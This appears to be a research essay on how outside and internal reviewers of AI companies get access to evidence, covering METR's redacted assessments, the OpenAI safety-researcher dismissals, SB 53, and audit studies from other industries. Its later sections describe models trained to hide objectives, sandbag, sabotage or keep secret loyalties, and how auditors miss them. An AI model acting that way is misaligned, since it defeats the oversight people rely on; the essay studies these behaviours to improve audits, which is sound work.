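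METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which readers therefore can't check. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers can't see why METR thought the acceleration might continue.

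Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence supports a stronger case than the public evidence does. That is plausible, since METR found the hidden evidence the most informative. But METR also says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's private access still gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall figure was higher than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's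 early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less basis for saying so.

### Who else may read the evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

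Byrne replied the same day under the same title (2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. His distinction between publishing and sharing in confidence seems right. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader is a risk and that it can't vet politicians as it vets METR's staff. That would be a good reason to make the committee read the report in a locked room, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether.

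Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a more basic objection to private evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that the study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods for measuring the risk, and she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants broadly agree on how to read receipts. Experts on AI risk have no such agreement, so they need to see the evidence to argue about it.

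### Redaction statements and the Frontier Risk Report

METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR puts this disclosure, the redaction summary, at the top of its reports. Like the right that Apollo and Transluce negotiated at OpenAI, it lets readers know when important evidence is missing.

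METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states in its opening summary that, except where noted, no information important to METR's conclusions was redacted from the report. The report assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

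METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it. A company could therefore keep non-public facts about itself out of the report but could not rewrite METR's conclusions.

Under this arrangement, any company could have left silently before approving its information, and readers might never have learned that it had taken part. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. Readers with other questions, such as how two companies' monitoring compares, therefore can't assume that the report includes everything relevant.

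### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also control information by punishing employees they believe shared too much. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

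OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke its rules on information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called this a breach of trust, denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. A company that gives staff access to its most dangerous models needs to trust them with information, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private.

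The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and also published the letter. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

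*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports each person's own account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that IT had not removed it even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

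OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders still don't know what information the company thinks the three researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rules it believes they broke. The researchers may have broken sensible rules, and OpenAI may also have treated small breaches as serious because it found the three troublesome.

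The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The agreement covers only one training run, but nobody has shown that the firings affected its scope.

### Why unclear rules expose staff who help an inquiry

An employee assigned to help outside investigators has to tell them confidential things. If the rules don't specify which things, the employee must decide many times a day, often in conversation. Suppose the employee answers 20 questions a day for six days, and one answer in 100 falls into a grey area. The chance that at least one of the 120 answers falls into it is about 70%. A manager who later wants to get rid of the employee will probably find a breach, and an honest manager who dismisses the employee for a serious offence will struggle to prove that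 the offence wasn't a pretext.

The contact's safest course is to say little, since companies rarely fire people for answering too briefly. A nervous contact will answer questions literally and send anything doubtful to a lawyer, whose review may take longer than the investigators' visit. The investigators then lose much of the cooperation that the company appointed the contact to provide, even if no executive wanted that.

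### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report serious risks, if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the report.

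An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly.

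SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR or other private evaluators, so the law would not by itself protect an employee for what they told METR. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who tells an assessor that some logs are missing will seldom have grounds to believe the risk is that large. Contractors and embedded assessors are not protected because they aren't the developer's employees, and an engineer on the reviewed team who has no responsibility for safety may not be protected either. The law does not entitle anyone to see records.

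Legislators had some reason to keep the list of recipients short, since a right to tell any outside group would make secrets very hard to keep. They could still add a narrow category, such as auditors the company has admitted under a written agreement.

### Remedies compared

Several remedies could protect secrets without leaving investigators or employees so exposed.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
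|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room | Weights, training methods and customer data against theft | Slower work, and a chance for the company to watch what investigators read |
| Logged read-only accounts | Records against alteration, and the company against unnoticed misuse | A log of searches that may reveal what investigators suspect |
| Written sharing rules | Staff who answer questions | Time to draft them, and disputes over cases nobody foresaw |
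| Neutral party who rules on redactions | Readers, against redactions that only prevent embarrassment | Delay, a fee and one more person who knows the secrets |
| Record of every refusal, sent to the board | Investigators, against quiet obstruction | Little staff time, but little benefit if directors ignore it |

American patent lawsuits offer a model for the reading room. Under the standard order of the federal court for northern California, a company shows its source code to the other side's experts on a secured computer with no internet connection. The experts can ask for limited printed extracts. The company may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy anything. An AI company could adopt the same limit on watching and also keep the access logs from the team under review. The room would need a lot of computing power, because investigators now use AI to search through more transcripts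 than they can read.

Written rules would help most with the problem that the October dismissals exposed. They could name the contacts, list the few subjects that need approval first, and treat everything else a contact says in good faith as authorised. If a contact made a mistake, the company would correct the rule and reserve dismissal for deliberate leaks. The company could start from an outline METR published in July 2026, which covers the access that outside investigations of AI misbehaviour might need and how investigators should share what they find.

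A neutral party would be harder to find. In 2025 METR read both versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged the redactions justified on balance. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the company's February 2026 report, does not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence. METR also wants to be invited back, so it is a poor choice to make the final decision. A retired judge with a technical adviser, on a fee that didn't depend on the rulings, would have less at stake. Anthropic might well have won most of the rulings on the November report, and readers would then have had an outside judgment that the secrets were real.

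The refusal record is the easiest remedy to adopt. A company could introduce both it and written sharing rules without revealing secrets to anyone new, so the fear that thieves or rivals will get those secrets is no reason to reject either.

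## Whether dependence changes what investigators report

The arguments for audit charters, legal rights and outside assessors all rest on the assumption that reviewers report less when they depend on the party they review. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it inside an AI company. The best evidence comes from factories, an aircraft maker, corporate audit departments and a bank supervisor. Most of it concerns reviewers who depended on the reviewed party for their pay or their next job. Researchers have studied dependence for access much less.

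### An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to measure its waste water and chimney gases in three seasons and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court's safeguards included limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

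The safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

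- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from technical colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit.

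About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The difference in average pollution is also partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

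Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence on two of them. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old one. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent repeat check made auditors more accurate at plants still under the old system. The data can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of payment by the central fund. Duflo and colleagues doubt that either would have worked well alone, because an auditor on a flat fee would still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors.

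Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings showed compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The researchers could therefore rule out that the new system had merely attracted more honest people. The firms evidently reported differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

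This is strong evidence about dependence for pay, but little evidence about dependence for access. Auditors under both systems arranged visits with the plant beforehand, and an auditor needs little explanation from a plant's engineers to sample its waste water. The result applies most directly to outside assessors of AI models, whom companies choose and sometimes pay. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because few respected assessors would invent a test result. An in-house safety team doesn't compete for customers, but its company could copy the repeat checks by having a second team rerun one in five of the first team's tests without notice.

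### Boeing employees who approve aircraft for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees have a role closer to that of an AI company's safety team. Boeing pays them, but they check its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Boeing and the FAA have repeatedly asked them about pressure from managers.

| Year and organiser | Who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation |
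|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | No figure |
| 2019, Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 44% | 37% |
| 2021, FAA | 32 people | 35% | No figure |
| 2022, Boeing | 71% of just over 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

The 2016 results come from the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Of the employees who reported undue pressure, 80% had experienced it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role as Boeing's experts and the regulator's representatives. The survey covered several airliners, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, so it can't show how much pressure employees working on the MAX faced.

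The later figures, most of which appear in AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, suggest conditions improved after the crashes. In 2022, 49% of the engineers thought interference had eased, and 45% saw no change. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran that survey for Boeing, said those who reported interference mostly gave examples from the past. But 29% of the engineers did not reply, so the share who had experienced interference could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the non-respondents had, to about 39%, if all of them had.

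The FAA's 35% is a much rougher figure because it represents only about 11 people, whose descriptions are more useful. The Tico Times reported that some said managers went "shopping" for a cooperative inspector. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reported that others said the pressure was not always overt and could come from fellow engineers who wanted to stay on schedule. One employee told the FAA, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it."

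That answer shows the main limitation of these surveys, which measure whether people felt pressure, not whether they approved something they should have rejected. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 came somewhat closer to measuring the latter. From more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, it found that the certifying staff still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The panel concluded that this fear affected how well they did their work for the regulator, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Boeing (2025) says the share who could work free from interference rose again in a 2024 survey, but gives no figure.

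Later events have not settled the matter. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing had paid a $3.1 million penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. When the FAA proposed the penalty in September 2025, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifying staff member, who had already decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, to approve it so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In July 2026 the FAA nevertheless gave Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after an eight-month review that Walsh (2026) described in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. The transport department's inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers that November, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing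 Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

Taking reviewers off Boeing's payroll would not remove all the pressure on them. The research organisation MITRE surveyed 7,000 of the FAA's own safety staff, and a quarter replied. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* reports that many respondents described pressure to accommodate the industry. When companies complained about expensive safety demands, FAA managers would tell staff to find a "win-win" solution. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply, but the survey at least shows that employing reviewers separately is not enough if their managers give in to complaints.

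The House committee's report also has evidence about access, from the case of MCAS, flight-control software that played a key role in both crashes. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, three months after the first crash. Even entirely objective FAA engineers might have missed the danger, because they relied on Boeing to tell them how the software worked. An AI safety team that relies on researchers to describe a model's training could miss a danger in the same way.

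### Audit departments that train future managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training post. They hire people into it who expect to become managers a few years later, or move existing employees there briefly before promoting them. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that more than half of companies with an internal audit department do this. An auditor may then have to criticise a department that could soon employ them.

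Messier and colleagues found that outside auditors charge higher fees to companies that use internal audit jobs as training posts for future managers. In an experiment to find out why, outside auditors judged internal auditors in these posts to be less objective than other internal auditors, but no less competent. The higher fees suggest that outside auditors rely less on such departments and do more of the checking themselves. But these findings reflect outside auditors' opinions of the internal auditors, who may be more honest than those opinions suggest.

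Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of board audit committees, then used company data to test the ideas from the interviews. Companies that rotated staff through internal audit had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. The difference was smaller if the department had stable leadership or supervision, if the board's audit committee oversaw it closely, or if managers gave it good direction.

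Neither pair of findings proves that ambition made auditors lenient. Companies with weak financial controls may be more likely to use training posts. Auditors who stay for only two years also know less, and a permanent head of department could make up for their inexperience without making them more willing to report problems. The outside auditors in Messier's experiment did not think competence was the problem, though they were judging hypothetical colleagues.

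The career incentive is very similar at an AI company, where a tester may hope for a job in research. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes several safeguards that the Institute of Internal Auditors has suggested for heads of audit who come from another department and expect to return to it. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head of audit, and look especially closely at how the audit unit covers that person's old department. If possible, the head should also report to someone outside that department. An AI company could use the same safeguards when a researcher joins the safety team for a year. It could also keep the team's leadership permanent, which seems to have helped the companies that Christ and colleagues studied.

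### David Beim's review of the New York Federal Reserve

The closest evidence on how depending on a team for access affects investigators comes from bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Dudley gave him unlimited access on condition that the results stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Beim interviewed dozens of employees, and his 2009 report later became public.

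Some of the New York Fed's supervisory staff had offices inside the banks they supervised. Bloomberg's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reports that these examiners had to get on well with bankers to work effectively, and tended to think avoiding confrontation would help. Many were reluctant to press banks to change. Examiners also said it was demoralising when senior managers failed to support them after a bank complained about intrusion, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

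Banks did not pay these examiners, and the examiners had legal authority to inspect the banks' records. They still felt they needed bankers' goodwill, presumably because someone had to explain the records. Investigators with a legal right of access may therefore still depend a good deal on the people they investigate.

A second review was more favourable. In December 2009 the Federal Reserve (2009) examined the operations of the New York supervisors and found them highly effective at quickly collecting information from many banks on subjects such as funding. The two reviews are compatible, because good relations may have helped examiners learn about a bank's problems and also made them less willing to act on what they learned.

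Beim's review is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. He studied one institution just after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, and had no comparison group of examiners who needed less from the banks. Some interviewees attributed the deference to a lack of seniority and training. Others were afraid of contradicting their own bosses, who often merged individual findings into a consensus that weakened them. A safety team that didn't depend on the investigated team for access could still have that problem if its managers disliked disagreement.

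### When familiarity helps

Some researchers have found that reviewers do better when they already know the organisation. An experiment published in *The Accounting Review* in 2015 tested rules that make companies change their outside auditors every few years. Supporters of these rules think auditors grow too friendly with long-standing clients. According to Thomson Reuters, rotation improved audits when the auditors believed the client was honest. But when auditors were sceptical, rotation reduced their effort and the quality of the accounts (University of Illinois, 2015). Tirole thought rotation made collusion harder, but this experiment suggests it can also make audits worse. Safety testers are presumably sceptical already, so moving them frequently between research teams might do more harm than good.

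The thesis *Refreshing the audit committee* offers similar evidence about company directors. Companies that filled a seat on the board's audit committee with an existing director tended to have better financial reporting, while those that recruited a new director did not. This may be because existing directors knew the company better. But boards choose whom to move, so well-run companies may simply have had more suitable directors already.

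These findings support the claim that embedded staff know what to look for, but they don't show that dependence is harmless, because a reviewer can know a team well without needing its favour. Directors who join the audit committee, for example, don't need the finance department to promote them. NASA's safety staff knew the shuttle programme well but depended on it for money, and they did not challenge its analysis of the foam strike on Columbia.

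### How an AI company could test the effect of access

None of these studies varied reviewers' need for access while keeping their pay and career prospects the same. An AI company could do this fairly cheaply with an exercise on paper. It would give 100 safety staff the same file on an invented model with a fault of debatable seriousness. It would tell half of them that their next review depended on help from the team that built the model, and the other half that a separate group would provide everything they needed. Each person would write a summary for executives. Outside readers who didn't know which half the writer was in would rate how serious each summary made the fault sound.

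A clear difference would show that expecting to need help is enough to make people soften a report. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because people may be more candid about an invented model than about colleagues they have to keep working with.

A trial with real reviews would be more convincing. For each review, the company would randomly decide whether the reviewed team or a separate control team supplied the checkpoints, logs and explanations. Reviewers would keep the same managers and pay. They would give their working notes to an outsider before writing the report, and a second team with full access would repeat some of the reviews. If a fault in the notes was missing from the report, or described much more mildly there, the reviewer had softened it. If only the second team found the fault, the first reviewer had missed it, perhaps for lack of access. The company needs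 to know which happens more often, because better access would help with missed faults but might do little for a reviewer who is afraid of a manager.

The company would need many reviews to detect a difference. Suppose reviewers softened 30% of serious findings when the reviewed team controlled access, and 10% when it didn't. The trial would need about 62 serious findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With one serious finding per major release and 110 days between releases, collecting all 124 findings would take about 37 years. The company could shorten the trial by including reviews of smaller updates, monitors and safeguards.

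Engineers might also remember a harsh report, regardless of who supplied the access for it, and be less helpful at the next review. To prevent this, the company would have to assign each whole research team to a single arrangement for the length of the trial. One developer probably doesn't have enough separate teams for that, so several would have to run the trial together.

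## How much access it takes to find a hidden fault

If a reviewer with an ordinary login could find nearly every fault that full access would reveal, the reviewed team could hide little by restricting access, and depending on that team would do little harm. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the fault, it can count how often the second succeeds, which is impossible when the faults are unknown.

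### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the AI systems that rate a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide those beliefs.

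*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data. Between them they studied its internal activity, searched the data and prompted the model in unusual ways. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers.

The game is weak evidence that the winning teams succeeded because of their extra access. If access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which they needed. Anthropic can't rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

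AI agents can repeat an investigation from scratch. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the model's hidden aim in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to finding the aim, which fits the human result. But the human and agent results both come from a single planted aim, and Anthropic had also used this test to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

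### Whether more tools help

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the investigator had | Runs in which it found the fault |
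|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper model that tried many varied prompts | 52% to 58%, depending on the type of prompt |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. The five that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest.

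Sheshadri and colleagues give several reasons. The investigator often ignored a tool, and it never tried one useful way of prompting in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Investigators that read the Petri reports questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them. In one case, a tool showed that a model's internal activity concerned programming competitions, but the investigator did not guess that the model was faking solutions to programming problems. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025, and newer ones would probably use the tools better. A human safety team might similarly waste access if it got a new tool without the time to learn it.

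None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which had seemed so useful in Anthropic's game. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested chat access and training-data access on small models with a secret loyalty to a politician. Scripted chat tests found nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician it was, but a review of the training data picked out planted examples.

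Success rates like these limit how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of faults, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds only 22%, the average on the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%.

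### Games that include harmless models

Real auditors do raise false alarms, and an auditor who suspected every model would miss no faulty ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore mixed harmless models with models that sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on a test than they could. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to judge five models. It was right about only one, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The opposing team had given the harmless models odd behaviors to make them look suspicious.

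The investigators then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but were still right about only two of the five models, slightly worse than the average from guessing by coin toss. The extra access helped them find a fault but did not enable them to clear the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues caution that results from a single team and so few models can't give reliable detection rates.

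Permission to train the models was also valuable because training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring the sandbagging models up to full performance. A safety team with this access may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without first proving that it was holding back.

Anthropic had better results when it tested its own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, though not to conceal it, and added two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out of its summary of about 2,100 conversations. Bowman found that evidence by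 reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A reviewer with only the summary would probably have cleared two saboteurs.

Knowledge of the company also mattered. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks that resembled Anthropic's own work, so the auditor had to produce realistic versions of those tasks. An outsider with the same login who didn't know how Anthropic's engineers use the model might have tested it on the wrong tasks.

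### Planted faults and natural ones

Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR was unimpressed by the success of auditors in Anthropic's auditing game, especially those with the training data, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or subtler.

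The training data for a planted fault contains whatever the researchers used to plant it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their faults with 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. A natural fault might come from a badly designed reward, and then there would be no such documents to find. The games therefore probably exaggerate the value of searching training data in particular.

But planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The opposing team in the sandbagging game designed its models to fool investigators. It trained the weakness in directly, so the models didn't need to plan it in their written reasoning, where a reviewer might have read it. A model that developed the same habit by accident might show signs of it there.

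The way researchers plant a fault can change which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some training methods damage a model's general abilities, while others leave unnatural traces in its internal activity. Across 19 models, one common tool for reading internal activity worked better on the less damaged ones, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the model's score on a general knowledge test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour helps with natural behaviour. The percentages from auditing games are therefore poor predictors of results in real audits, and the ranking of tools may not carry over either. Still, the games show that capable people who can only talk to a model miss some faults.

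### Attestation in place of inspection

An investigator who can't check a claim can ask the company to confirm it in writing. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test scores and its monitoring of the model weren't misleading. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording and some details from the published report.

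METR later published a summary of what OpenAI had told it about a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| What OpenAI stated | What would follow if it were wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Harmless-looking reasoning would no longer be good evidence of harmless intentions |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | METR's scores could be far too low |
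| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | METR might have reached a conclusion that OpenAI's own staff could refute |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | The model could do more damage inside OpenAI than METR assumed |

METR said it had assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. The first matters a lot because METR read the model's reasoning partly to check that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. If that statement was wrong, it could have misled METR about the model's abilities as well as its intentions.

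A company can honestly give a wrong answer, as Anthropic did at first about the training pressure on Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a later technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward system for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time, so Anthropic's staff could have sincerely stated that it had not happened.

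OpenAI found a similar problem by building a system to scan its past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI graders that scored some of OpenAI's recent models in training had been able to see the models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Assessors could ask for the results of such a scan, which would be much better evidence than a manager's recollection.

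METR has tried to check attestations by talking to staff. For the 2025 review, it asked Anthropic for permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. METR interviewed only one employee before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Such an interview could expose a deliberate falsehood, but not an error that nobody at the company had noticed.

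### Matching access to the question

The access investigators need depends on what they are asking about a model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access (to a model's answers), grey-box access (to some of its internal workings) and white-box access (to all of them, including the weights). They add "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release.

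To find out whether a model is capable of serious harm, investigators mostly need access to the model itself, including a version without the usual refusals, its unedited reasoning, plenty of computing time and, judging by the sandbagging game, permission to train it. As with a bank's security test, starting with more access leaves more time for the harder parts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly predicts that grey-box access, which in its scheme includes permission to train the model on chosen data, can make results more accurate.

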